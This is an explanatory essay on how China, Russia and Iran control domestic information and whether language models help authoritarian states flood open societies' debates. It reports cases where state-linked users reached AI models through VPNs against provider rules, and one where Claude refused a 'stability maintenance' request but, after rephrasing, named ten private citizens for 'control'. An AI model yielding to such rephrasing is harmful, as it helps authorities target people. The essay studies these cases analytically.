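# Authoritarian information control and the use of language models to flood open societies

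## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

Authoritarian states try to control what their own people can read, say and find, and several also publish covertly in other countries' debates. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now figure in both activities, as two cases from China show. From August 2023, Chinese rules required AI services to pass screening and register before the public could use them. In the first half of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and local authorities punished several website operators for giving people on the mainland access to ChatGPT, according to Feng's *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described people in China using ChatGPT to write posts for foreign readers,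 in the voice of ordinary Americans complaining that data centres were pushing up electricity bills. These users probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. They reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location.

Access to ChatGPT from China is restricted partly by its American maker, OpenAI, which refuses service to the country, so these operators were evading the company's rules as well as their own country's. The Chinese ban applies more clearly to those who offer the service than to those who use it, and the South China Morning Post has placed ChatGPT in a "legal grey area". Some Chinese developers still reach foreign models through grey-market relay services, and Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, reported that the security ministry was cautioning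 them about it in June 2026.

### The argument in five premises

Some writers draw a general argument from cases like this. Authoritarian states, they say, gain twice from language models, because they can fill the debate of open societies with cheap text while keeping outside text from their own people. The argument rests on five premises:

1. Authoritarian states can keep foreign information out.
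2. Open societies cannot do the same, or will not.
3. Language models make propaganda much cheaper.
4. States are using language models this way.
5. The output harms public debate.

The premises about who can close their borders to information concern law and institutions, and people could have argued over them in 2010. Only the cost premise is about the technology, and lowering everyone's costs gives one side an advantage only if the other side cannot use the same tool, or cannot use it in the same places. In *Manufacturing Deceit*, Saab (2024) describes the usual worry that cheaper and more automated production could flood democracies with deceptive material that "drowns out genuine, high-quality information". But she also reports that some experts expect fact-checkers and independent journalists to gain more from the technology than authoritarians do, and in 2024 she thought it too early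 to say whether authoritarian powers were getting a decisive advantage.

A state that uses a chatbot for propaganda has shown what it wants, and perhaps what it can produce, but not that anybody read the result or was harmed by it. OpenAI found no meaningful spread of the data-centre posts beyond the operation's own accounts.

### Language models, and who can watch them

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which fragment of text is likely to come next. It writes an answer by adding one fragment at a time, making a new prediction after each. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, so that a request for forty short comments produces forty comments. Saab uses bird photographs to explain how generative AI differs from older AI. Earlier systems could label the species in a picture, while generative ones can make hundreds of new pictures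 of the same bird. Propagandists can similarly generate text in bulk. OpenAI's June 2026 report describes one group of Chinese operators who requested batches of comments with a character limit and a colloquial tone, in English, Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese characters that Taiwanese readers use.

How easily this misuse can be policed depends largely on where the model runs. A *provider* such as OpenAI keeps the model on its own computers, so every request passes through them. The company can train the model to refuse some requests, look for suspicious patterns in the rest, and close accounts. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model privately. The developer then can't see the requests and has no account to close. A user with some skill can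 also retrain the model so that it stops refusing.

Most Chinese laboratories release their models with open weights, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). That may change, because in mid-2026 China's commerce ministry held a month of meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and the startup Z.ai about limiting foreigners' access to the best systems.

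A provider's refusal may not stop a covert campaign when other models are available. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user connected with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The reports also mentioned AI models, especially Chinese ones, running on the operators' own machines. Because providers publish what they catch on their own systems, the public evidence on this subject is skewed toward operators who use monitored models.

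An *influence operation* is an organised attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. It need not contain any false statements. The data-centre posts linked to legitimate news stories about electricity prices, and the deception was about who was posting them. A state broadcaster that publishes propaganda under its own name is not running an influence operation. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* uses a similar definition, covering efforts that rely at least partly on covert activity.

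Saab prefers the term "information manipulation" and reserves it for authoritarian regimes and their proxies. That seems to me too narrow for testing the argument, since democracies, exile groups and hired firms have also run covert campaigns and should not be ruled out by definition.

### Fear, friction and flooding

Censorship can be partial. In *Censored* (2018), Margaret Roberts, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, divides the censor's methods into three kinds. *Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, 2026), a review of the research, uses the same division.

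*Fear* is the threat of punishment for writing or passing on the wrong thing. *Friction* makes information slower, more expensive or harder to reach without banning it outright. The standard example is a blocked website that determined people can still reach through a VPN, though most don't bother. *Flooding* means publishing so much other material that the unwelcome item is hard to find or to tell from the rest, so nobody has to delete it.

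The methods overlap in practice. Talgatova points out that friction and flooding can each suppress information by making it harder to find, while also steering readers towards what the state wants them to see. She adds that outside information is often available to people who never look for it, perhaps because they do not see the official version as biased. The premise that authoritarian states can keep foreign information out therefore requires only that enough people never see it, even if some of it gets through.

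The division also helps explain why flooding is the method that works best across borders. Friction requires some control over the reader's network, and fear usually requires police, but flooding requires only accounts on a platform that anyone can join. Fear can cross borders in a narrower form. The Chinese operators in OpenAI's February report, for example, impersonated US officials to intimidate critics living abroad. But this works on one person at a time and has little effect on a whole country's debate.

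### Flooding before language models

The best evidence on domestic flooding comes from two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 468,000 people in Jiangxi province, which an anonymous blogger leaked in December 2014. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) extracted from the emails 43,757 posts that workers had written to order and reported to the office. Chinese internet users call such writers the "50 cent party", after the fee they supposedly earn per post, but the researchers found no sign of such a fee. More than 200 government agencies accounted for 99.3% of the posts, and writing them appears to have been part of officials' ordinary jobs.

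King and colleagues estimated that about 80% of these commentators' leaked posts were cheerleading, such as tributes to revolutionary martyrs or expressions of general good feeling about China. They sorted a random sample of 200 posts by hand and found none that argued a controversial point or taunted a foreign country. Before this, almost everyone who had written about the commentators, including King and colleagues, had assumed that the commentators argued with the government's critics.

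The posts also came in bursts. At 5:30 one afternoon in 2013, the Zhanggong office flagged popular posts about riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region. By eight that evening it was reporting hundreds of new posts of its own, about local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream" slogan. The researchers infer from timing like this that the posts were meant to change the subject when crowds might form. I think that is plausible but not proven, because they could not measure how much the posts distracted anyone.

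To see whether Zhanggong was typical, the researchers took a random sample of 100 counties and looked for accounts that engaged with the county government's page and had ten followers or fewer. Cheerleading made up 64% of what these accounts posted. Posing as ordinary users, the researchers then sent private messages to a sample of the suspected accounts, praising a comment and asking whether its author had any experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term. Among those who answered, 59% of the suspected accounts said yes, compared with 57% of writers already known from the leak and 19% of accounts that probably had no connection with the work. Only 6.5% of the people contacted replied, but the close match between suspected and known writers is hard to explain if the suspicion was wrong.

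The study's famous number, 448 million fabricated posts a year, comes from a chain of multiplications:

- The leak held 30,215 posts from one 365-day period. The team had found 1,031 single-purpose accounts in the district, of which the leak covered 202, so they scaled up to about 154,000 posts.
- That gave 0.53 posts per internet user in Zhanggong, and applying the rate to all of Jiangxi gave 10.65 million.
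- Applying Jiangxi's rate to China's 618 million internet users gave 448 million for 2013.

Each step assumes that the larger area behaves like the smaller one. The calculation also implies about 20 million internet users in Jiangxi at one step but uses 14.68 million at the next. With 20 million in both places, the national total falls to roughly 328 million. King and colleagues also claim that one in every 178 posts on commercial sites was fabricated, but 212 million out of 80 billion, the figures they use, is about one in 377. Correcting these errors still leaves an estimate of hundreds of millions of posts a year. King and colleagues searched for signs of automation and found strong evidence that people wrote the posts, which is work a language model could do instead.

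In Russia's best-known effort of the period, the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, also paid staff to post under invented identities, including those of American activists before the 2016 presidential election. US prosecutors alleged in a February 2018 indictment that the company had hundreds of employees and was part of a wider project whose monthly budget had passed $1.25 million by September 2016.

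*The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model* (Paul and Matthews, 2016), a study for the American research institute RAND, gave the Russian approach its lasting name. It describes propaganda spread quickly, in high volume, through many channels at once, and without regard for the truth. The Russian approach shares a reliance on quantity with the Zhanggong work but little else, since the Chinese posts mostly avoided contested claims.

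China used flooding at home before using it abroad. Published accounts of its paid commentators go back at least to 2008, while Spamouflage, the best-known Chinese network of fake accounts aimed at foreigners, came to public notice in 2019. The order is less clear in Russia. Paul and Matthews trace the change in Russian methods to the 2008 war in Georgia, and RAND's *Russian Propaganda Is Pervasive, and America Is Behind the Power Curve* (2016) describes the firehose as aimed at audiences "foreign and domestic". But a Russian reporter who got inside the Internet Research Agency in 2013 found staff commenting on Russian politics for Russian readers, some years before the agency became notorious abroad.

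### The Breakout Scale

The number of posts an operation produces is a poor measure of how far they spread. Ben Nimmo's 2020 paper *The Breakout Scale* proposes grading operations by their spread, using only what an investigator can observe at the time. Nimmo was then at Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, and later joined OpenAI, whose threat reports use the scale.

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
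|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people repeat it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence |

In its June 2026 report, OpenAI put one of the Chinese campaigns, a set of posts and cartoons about tariffs and technology, in Category One. Most of the posts drew little or no visible engagement.

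The scale estimates an operation's likely impact without measuring any change in the people it targets, according to Brookings, the think tank that published the scale. This makes it quick to apply, but a high category doesn't prove that an operation persuaded anyone. Category Six, the highest, oddly counts a call for violence that nobody heeds the same as a change in government policy. An alarmed official reaction could also lift an otherwise minor operation into that category. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* identifies operations that never try to go viral as the cases where the scale reaches its limits. A campaign meant for a handful of officials could do exactly what its organizers wanted and still rank at the bottom.

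## How do authoritarian states close their own information space?

China, Russia and Iran all keep large parts of the internet from their people, but they have done so in different ways. China put up its barriers while most of its people were still offline. Russia let people get used to WhatsApp and YouTube and is now taking them away. Iran filtered heavily for years and then, twice in 2026, cut almost all contact with foreign networks. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries on internet freedom, gave China 9 points out of 100 in 2025. Radio Farda's *فریدام هاوس* (2026) reports that Iran fell from 13 points to 9 in the 2026 edition.

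### Blocking at the border

To open a website, a phone or computer looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, and then connects to that address. Whoever controls the cables leaving the country can interfere with both steps. China's Great Firewall returns false addresses for banned sites, drops traffic to certain addresses, and breaks connections that carry a banned site's name. Encryption hides the page a person is reading but usually not the name of the site, which the device sends openly as it connects.

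*How Great is the Great Firewall?* (Hoang et al., 2021) tested an average of 411 million domain names a day for nine months and found that China's firewall returned false DNS answers for about 311,000 of them. About 41,000 of those appear to be harmless sites blocked by accident because their names contained a banned one. The count is a poor measure of how much reading the firewall prevents, since YouTube and an abandoned blog each count as one name.

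*Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports that Iran's filters use much the same methods. Some networks apply nearly complete filtering and others almost none.

Russia started later, and its task was harder because its internet had developed with many operators and foreign connections. A law of November 2017 required VPN services to block banned sites for their Russian users or be blocked themselves. In 2018 the regulator, Roskomnadzor, tried to block the messaging app Telegram by banning millions of Amazon and Google addresses. The bans knocked out unrelated services, but Telegram kept working. The "sovereign internet" law of 2019 required every operator to install filtering equipment that Roskomnadzor controls directly. The next three-year budget sets aside a record 60 billion rubles for traffic filtering, according to Meduza's *Russia has spent a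 decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026).

### Slowing the internet down and switching it off

A state can also use equipment like this to degrade a service without banning it. YouTube became very slow for Russian users from the summer of 2024, and officials said Google had neglected its servers. This is friction in Roberts's sense, and it leaves people unsure whom to blame.

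Shutdowns are a much cruder method. *Two phones and an app* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that since 2025 the FSB, Russia's security service, has ordered phone companies to turn off mobile internet for days at a time in regions across the country, saying that Ukrainian drones can navigate by it. Moscow lost mobile service for 19 days in March 2026. Officials said that restrictions they imposed in parts of Ulyanovsk region in November 2025 would last until the end of the war. Freedom House's latest survey, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), also describes a February 2026 law that lets the FSB order shutdowns once the president issues a decree.

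In September 2025 the Russian government drew up a register of "socially significant services" that operators should keep running during a shutdown. The register includes state media, the social networks VK and Odnoklassniki, and the state-backed messenger Max. Phones can then reach only what the state has approved, whereas an ordinary firewall blocks only what the censor has banned. The system doesn't yet work reliably. During the shutdowns around Victory Day in May 2026, people reported that even listed sites failed to load.

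Iran went further on 8 January 2026, when it cut off nearly all internet traffic across its border during nationwide protests. Traffic began to collapse at about 8 p.m. Tehran time and had nearly stopped by 10:15 p.m. At first the authorities also cut landlines and the National Information Network, the domestic network they had built to keep services running without the global internet. Aceto and colleagues note that this isolated people even more than the shutdown during the June 2025 war with Israel, which reduced international traffic by about 90% but left millions with partial access.

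*A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) measured the cuts by counting the machines in Iran that show up in scans from abroad.

| | Visible machines | Share of normal |
|---|---|---|
| Early January 2026 | about 935,000 | 100% |
| Low point of the first shutdown (8–25 January) | about 19,000 | 2% |
| Low point of the second shutdown (1 March–26 May) | about 10,000 | 1% |

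The second shutdown began just after the United States and Israel attacked the country. It lasted 86 days by this count, or about 88 by Vesteinsson's, and is the longest nationwide shutdown Freedom House has recorded in 16 years of surveys.

Iran could shut off foreign internet traffic because nearly all of it passes through one state company. In 2019 the authorities did this partly by withdrawing the announcements that networks exchange to route traffic to Iranian addresses. The share of Iranian address blocks with a live announcement fell from 85% to 55%, which outside observers could easily see. In 2022 and 2026 most announcements stayed up while the company's equipment discarded the traffic, so anyone monitoring only the announcements would have missed the shutdowns.

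The counts cover machines that answer requests from abroad, not people, and they cannot show what still worked inside the country. After each restoration, the count jumped to about 3.6 times its old level. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced most of the increase to border equipment that was sending fake replies for machines that did not exist. The collapse itself is not in doubt, since traffic data from several companies also show the first shutdown.

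A state can't easily sustain an internet shutdown for long, because it stops businesses as well as dissidents. In 2022 Iran limited the damage by cutting only mobile networks, at night, for roughly 100 hours in total. By May 2026 it had another way to limit the damage. Telecom companies began selling "Internet Pro", a connection to the global internet at five times the usual price, to subscribers who agreed to surveillance. If this lasts, the people whose work most depends on foreign contact will be able to reach the global internet, and the state will have less reason to reconnect everyone else.

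### Domestic platforms and replacement apps

Most people spend most of their time online on a handful of platforms, so a state that controls those platforms has less need to filter traffic at the border. In China the platforms do much of the censoring, since the law holds them responsible for what users post. A message about the Tiananmen killings on WeChat, the country's main messaging app, may appear on the sender's screen but never reach the recipient, according to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*. Users long got around keyword filters with puns such as "river crab", which in Chinese sounds like the official euphemism for censorship, and companies employed thousands of people to catch these puns.

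In the research Talgatova reviews, Chinese censors concentrate on posts that could help people gather or that challenge the Communist Party's right to rule, and are more tolerant of some complaints about government performance. Private firms may also censor more than officials require. In one Russian study she cites, media companies disproportionately turned down advertisements with anti-government messages even when no official had told them to.

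Russia is trying to move people onto a controlled platform, Max, which the technology company VK launched in 2025. That August, Roskomnadzor restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram. From September, sellers had to preinstall Max on new phones, and in February 2026 the authorities blocked WhatsApp outright. The Moscow Times reported in *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026) that the major mobile carriers agreed at the end of July 2026 to stop charging for data used by Max. Max is also on the list of services that should keep working during an internet shutdown, while people need a VPN to use its rivals.

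Many Russians have installed Max without trusting it. An interior designer in Moscow told The Straits Times that she keeps it on a second phone because she fears it could track her, which VK denies. According to sources close to the Kremlin, even loyal officials carry separate phones, and some remove the microphone and camera from the one with Max.

### Punishment, and the people who have to find the targets

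A state cannot punish everyone who reads or writes forbidden material, so it relies on people believing they might be caught. China has required real-name registration for internet services since at least 2012. Since September 2025, Russia has fined people for deliberately searching for material on its official list of extremist content. Iran went much further in January 2026, when the authorities killed thousands of people and imprisoned around 50,000, some of whom had only posted criticism of the government or support for the protesters.

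Finding people to punish used to take a lot of reading, which language models do well. *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* (TechCrunch, 2025) described a dataset of 133,000 examples for teaching a language model to flag posts on subjects such as police corruption and rural poverty. The Insider writes that models have removed the need for large numbers of human moderators in China, but it gives no figures.

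The most detailed cases come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report on users banned from the company's model, Claude. Anthropic linked one Chinese account to a municipal cyber police unit that used Claude to collect posts, query a government surveillance database and write daily reports on sensitive incidents. In a related case, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. After the user rephrased the request, Claude gave guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean stopping them from petitioning or summoning them for a coercive talk. A third Chinese operation, probably a contractor's, used Claude to score 15 to 30 or more foreign articles a day for political sensitivity and rewrite criticism in approved vocabulary.

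The labour savings can be large. One Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. In Iran, a unit that claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition accounts.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence work, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI was making state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. That fits these cases, but lower costs may let governments watch more people. The ten citizens included ordinary people likely to file official complaints, and a police force with few analysts might not have had time for all of them.

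Anthropic chose the most notable cases to publish, so they can't be used to estimate how common the practice is. The published cases also rarely include what happened to the targets. Bans have limited effect. A consultant used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system runs on local models and kept working after the ban.

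Buying the technology doesn't guarantee results either. The FSB commissioned a system called Pauk ("spider") to read the media, pick out activists and forecast protests, but the contractor failed to deliver a working version.

### What Chinese chatbots are allowed to answer

Chatbots are especially hard to censor because nobody has written their answers in advance. China responded by regulating models before release. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* of August 2023 set the screening and registration rules, require services to uphold "core socialist values," and forbid output that incites subversion or damages the country's image. Services that could shape public opinion must register, and the regulator had registered 302 of them by the end of 2024.

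A technical standard of February 2024, TC260-003, turned these duties into numbers. The developer has to do the following:

- Reject any source of training text if more than 5% of it is "illegal or harmful", a category that includes political content.
- Keep a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords.
- Write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and show that at least 90% of a sample of answers are acceptable.
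- Write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and show that it refuses at least 95% of a sample.
- Write at least 500 questions that it should answer, and show that it refuses no more than 5% of a sample.

Under the last requirement, a model must give acceptable answers to questions on topics including China's political system, history and revolutionary martyrs, so a developer can't pass by building a chatbot that refuses to discuss politics. A national standard with the same basic design replaced this one in November 2025. Other rules have required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and that December the regulator proposed further controls on chatbots that imitate human companions.

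In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, published in PNAS Nexus, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

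The Chinese models refused more often than the American ones even when asked in English. Pan and Xu take this as a sign that developers' deliberate choices matter more than the training text. A model could learn to refuse without its developers intending it, because the Chinese web it learned from is already censored, but if that were the whole explanation, asking in English should remove most of the gap. Their inference is reasonable, though developers choose the English training text as well. The newest American model tested was GPT-4o, which is now several generations old, so the percentages describe models of that period better than today's.

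For *The Party's AI* (2025), the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department, assembled 200 politically sensitive images and asked Chinese models about them. It found censorship at several layers, so a user may encounter both a filter around the model and censorship trained into the model itself.

These rules apply only to services offered to the public in China, so they do not cover someone who runs a foreign open-weight model at home. But most people will use the chatbot already on their phone.

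### Who else keeps information out

Foreign companies also contribute to this closure by restricting access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic leave China, Russia and Iran off their lists of supported countries, and when Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to the Iranian surveillance units, it cited its regional policy among the reasons. In September 2025, Anthropic extended the policy to businesses that are majority-owned from unsupported countries, wherever they operate. The companies give legal and security reasons for these restrictions, and the surveillance cases illustrate the security risk. But police and contractors in China still gained access, in two of the cases through the same commercial VPN. A student in China who wants to ask Claude about Tiananmen faces the same restrictions, but has fewer resources to get around them and more to fear.

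The United States also cut the supply of news. In March 2025 President Trump ordered deep cuts at the agency that funds Voice of America, Radio Free Asia and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, and Voice of America put most of its staff on leave within days. Radio Free Asia, which reported in Mandarin, Tibetan and Uyghur, stopped producing news at the end of October 2025 and resumed some broadcasts to China early in 2026. Radio Farda, the Persian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, has kept publishing. China had spent decades jamming such stations and, as Talgatova mentions, even banned the sale of shortwave radios. The cuts reduced these broadcasts without any effort on China's part.

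### How much still gets in

*The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) provides the best evidence on demand for uncensored information. In an experiment with about 1,800 participants that began in late 2015, Chen and Yang gave university students in Beijing 18 months of free access to a tool that bypasses the Great Firewall. Nearly half of the students who received the tool never used it, and almost none of those who did use it spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Cost and technical difficulty could not explain this, since the experiment had removed both.

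For four months, some of the students also received newsletters encouraging them to read the foreign press and quizzes that paid small sums for correct answers about its stories. They began reading blocked news and continued after the payments stopped. They became more knowledgeable, more sceptical of the government and less optimistic about the economy, but little of what they learned spread to their roommates. Chen and Yang conclude that the censorship system could survive giving many more people open access. Students at good universities are usually more curious about foreign news than the average citizen, which makes the low demand more striking.

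These students had grown up behind the firewall, so they had no habit of reading what it blocked. People react differently when a censor takes away something they already use. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) studies China's overnight block of Instagram during the 2014 Hong Kong protests. Many users got a VPN to return to their photographs, then also used it to join Twitter and Facebook and read political pages that China had blocked for years.

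Russia is now repeating that experience on a far larger scale. In March 2026 people downloaded the five most popular VPN services from the Google Play store 9.2 million times, 14 times as often as a year earlier. The authorities have restricted hundreds of VPNs, and in April banks, government offices and large retailers began turning away visitors who had one switched on. Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections* (2026) reports that ten VPN services saw tighter restrictions within a week of September's parliamentary elections. Antipov (2026), in *Одна минута на 19 IP-адресов. Администраторы VPN рассказали, как ускорились блокировки*, covered an analysis of 1.3 million messages about the blocking, in which VPN administrators said it was getting faster.

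Estimates of messenger use in Russia conflict. CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026) gives estimates from the consultancy Digital Budget of how many people open each app on an Android device at least once a month. By this measure, WhatsApp fell from 82 million users to 57.9 million between September 2025 and September 2026, while Telegram rose from 91 million to 114 million despite the restrictions. The 114 million figure looks high for Android devices alone in a country of about 145 million people. Antipov's *WhatsApp минус 43%, Telegram минус 49%* (2026), a June article about Russians spending less time online, reports that both messengers lost nearly half their audience. Both sources could be roughly right if people still open Telegram but use it much less, since someone who opens the app once a month counts the same as someone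 who uses it all day.

Blocking has also hurt the Kremlin politically. President Putin's approval in a state pollster's surveys fell from 75.1% in February to 65.6% in April, and frustration with the internet curbs is one of several likely reasons, along with rising prices and weariness with the war. In April he told officials that focusing only on bans was "counterproductive", but the blocking resumed after the elections.

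Iran has shown that a government willing to accept the consequences can close nearly every route to outside information at once. *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) reports that even after the government reconnected the country, users found the internet slower than before, and Instagram and TikTok were hard to reach through many VPNs.

None of these figures measures how many people get outside news. The interior designer in Moscow turns on her VPN to chat with friends on WhatsApp and turns it off to buy a train ticket. Like the Instagram users of 2014, she can now also use her VPN to read a foreign newspaper, but most of the students in Chen and Yang's study had the same access and did not use it for foreign news.

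## Why might openness be a disadvantage, and is the argument sound?

In the 1990s most Western observers expected the internet to help open up dictatorships. By 2018, after Russia's interference in the 2016 American presidential election, several writers were asking whether the internet had instead made democracies easier to attack. They had different reasons for this worry, and language models strengthen some of those reasons but barely affect others.

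### Coverage, access and attention

Jack Goldsmith and Stuart Russell's *Strengths Become Vulnerabilities* (2018) compares two leaks. Goldsmith teaches law at Harvard, and Russell was a British official on loan to the university, not the AI researcher of the same name. In 2016 Russian hackers stole emails from the Democratic National Committee and released them in daily instalments. American media covered each batch, and the government had no lawful way to stop the coverage. When Russia's role emerged, Americans fought over that too. The Panama Papers, a leak of files from an offshore law firm, contained material about Vladimir Putin that Goldsmith and Russell consider far more damning than the emails. Putin called the leak an American operation, controlled how Russian media covered it, and won re-election in 2018.

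Part of this contrast comes from elections and has little to do with information. American voters can remove their government, a choice Russian voters had no comparable version of, so changing a few American minds before a close election can matter a great deal. A country could filter its internet heavily and still have this weakness if it held honest elections.

Goldsmith and Russell list several other American strengths that attackers can exploit, such as valuable trade secrets and heavy reliance on computer networks, but these mostly help hackers rather than propagandists. They do not claim that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, and accept that the Cold War showed propaganda could work against authoritarian states. They also thought China was probably more exposed to foreign propaganda than Russia, because its people did more online.

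Christopher Walker and Jessica Ludwig gave the argument its best-known label in *The Meaning of Sharp Power* (2017), when both worked at the National Endowment for Democracy, a foundation that the US government funds. They used "sharp power" to mean influence that tries to "pierce, penetrate, or perforate" another country's politics and media, whereas soft power works by attraction. In *How Sharp Power Threatens Soft Power*, Joseph Nye, the political scientist who coined "soft power", called sharp power a new term for an old threat, though he agreed that China and Russia were exploiting an "asymmetry of openness".

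Many of the Chinese cases in *What Is "Sharp Power"?* (Walker, 2018) involve suppressing speech rather than flooding. In August 2017, for example, Cambridge University Press removed about 300 articles from a Chinese website that carried its journal *China Quarterly*, because a Chinese regulator had threatened to make all the publisher's journals inaccessible in China. China could make this threat to a British publisher only because it controls what readers in China can access, and a language model would have added almost nothing to its leverage.

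Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, makes the version of this argument most relevant to easily mass-produced text in *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?* (2017). Judges developed American free-speech law in the twentieth century to protect speakers from a government that might jail them. They assumed that few people would speak publicly and that listeners had time to hear them. Now almost anyone can publish and attention is scarce, so someone can bury an opinion by filling listeners' time with other material, without silencing the speaker. American law does little to prevent this and could even obstruct a remedy. Wu expects that a ban on platforms taking foreign governments' money for election material would face a First Amendment challenge.

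The Knight First Amendment Institute published both Wu's essay and a reply, in which a critic objected that these problems seem prominent only because American courts have been so successful at stopping government censorship. This is a good defence of the First Amendment, but it doesn't provide a remedy for flooding.

Wu argues that flooding works because readers have limited time and attention. This is true in closed societies too, and one of his main examples is the Chinese government flooding its own citizens. If he is right, flooding does not need an open society to work, although openness determines who can join in.

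### What people need to agree on

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, tried to explain why disinformation that steadies the government in Russia unsettles the United States. *Information Attacks on Democracies* (Farrell and Schneier, 2018) summarises the theory from their longer paper, *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy*. They distinguish *common political knowledge*, which nearly everyone in a society accepts, from *contested political knowledge*, on which people disagree, and argue that democracies and autocracies need different things in each category.

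| | Democracy | Autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| People need to agree on | How elections and government work, who the political groups are and what they stand for | Who will rule in the long term, and with what goals |
| Disagreement or uncertainty helps with | Policy, such as taxes and regulation | How much support the government's opponents have, and who might join them |
| A damaging attack | Makes people doubt the vote count, or whether other citizens are real | Lets people learn how many others share their discontent |

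The paper's example of an attack on an autocracy is Tunisia before the Arab Spring. The government made everyone support it in public, so people who hated it could not tell how many others felt the same. Facebook let them find out, and when an incident set off a protest, they could organise quickly.

In this theory, openness is not a disadvantage in general, because each system has a weakness that the other lacks. Goldsmith and Russell treat a free press as a vulnerability regardless of what the attacker publishes. For Farrell and Schneier, the damage depends on the subject. A thousand fake posts about tax rates add to a kind of dispute that democracies handle routinely. A thousand posts alleging that officials threw away ballots do more damage because they attack something voters need to agree on.

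The Chinese posts about data centres and electricity bills fall between the two. They were about ordinary politics, but their invented authors could mislead Americans about what their neighbours think.

Farrell and Schneier support the theory with examples rather than measurements, and they don't say how much doubt a democracy can withstand. It can withstand some, since losing candidates often complain about elections without the system failing. Readers can use the theory to identify which posts to worry about, but not to estimate how many would do harm.

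### How much attention a flood can take

Suppose that T honest items and F planted ones exist on some subject, and that a reader comes across them at random. The planted share of her reading is F/(T + F). If there are 1,000 honest items, 100 planted ones make up about 9% of what she reads, and 1,000 planted ones make up 50%.

Real readers follow people they know and see what platforms recommend, rather than drawing items at random, so a new account with no followers has little chance of reaching them. If each planted item gets w times the reach of an honest one, the planted share of what a reader sees becomes wF/(T + wF), where T is the number of honest items and F the number of planted ones. With 1,000 of each and w = 0.01, the planted items fall from half of a reader's reading to about 1%.

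An operator can make up for poor reach by planting more items. At w = 0.01, the operator needs T/w planted items, or 100,000, for them to make up half of her reading again. Language models could make that much text affordable, but the operator would still need accounts to post it from, and a platform that notices the extra traffic can lower w further. Persuading one newspaper to repeat a single item may help the operator more than thousands of additional posts.

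T includes only the honest items on a given subject, so an obscure local dispute is much easier to flood than a presidential election. If only five honest items exist, 1,000 planted items with the same poor reach make up two-thirds of her reading.

By the same arithmetic, censorship at home raises the planted share of what people see. Suppose a government's blocking and slowing cuts the reach of the 1,000 honest items to a hundredth, while 100 planted items keep their full reach. The planted share is then 100/(10 + 100), or 91%, up from 9% without censorship. A government can adjust the reach of both kinds of item on platforms it controls, but it can't directly adjust either on a foreign platform.

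The two gains in the asymmetry argument are therefore largely separate. Blocking outside information makes domestic propaganda far more powerful, but China's firewall does not make a fake account more visible to readers in Ohio. The main exception is when a state uses access to its closed market as leverage, as China did with Cambridge University Press.

### Closed systems can mislead their rulers

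A government that punishes criticism also stops hearing about its own failures. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) gives the example of Wuhan at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China had built an online system for reporting diseases, but local officials instead punished a doctor who warned of a SARS-like illness and kept announcing "no new cases" until important political meetings had ended.

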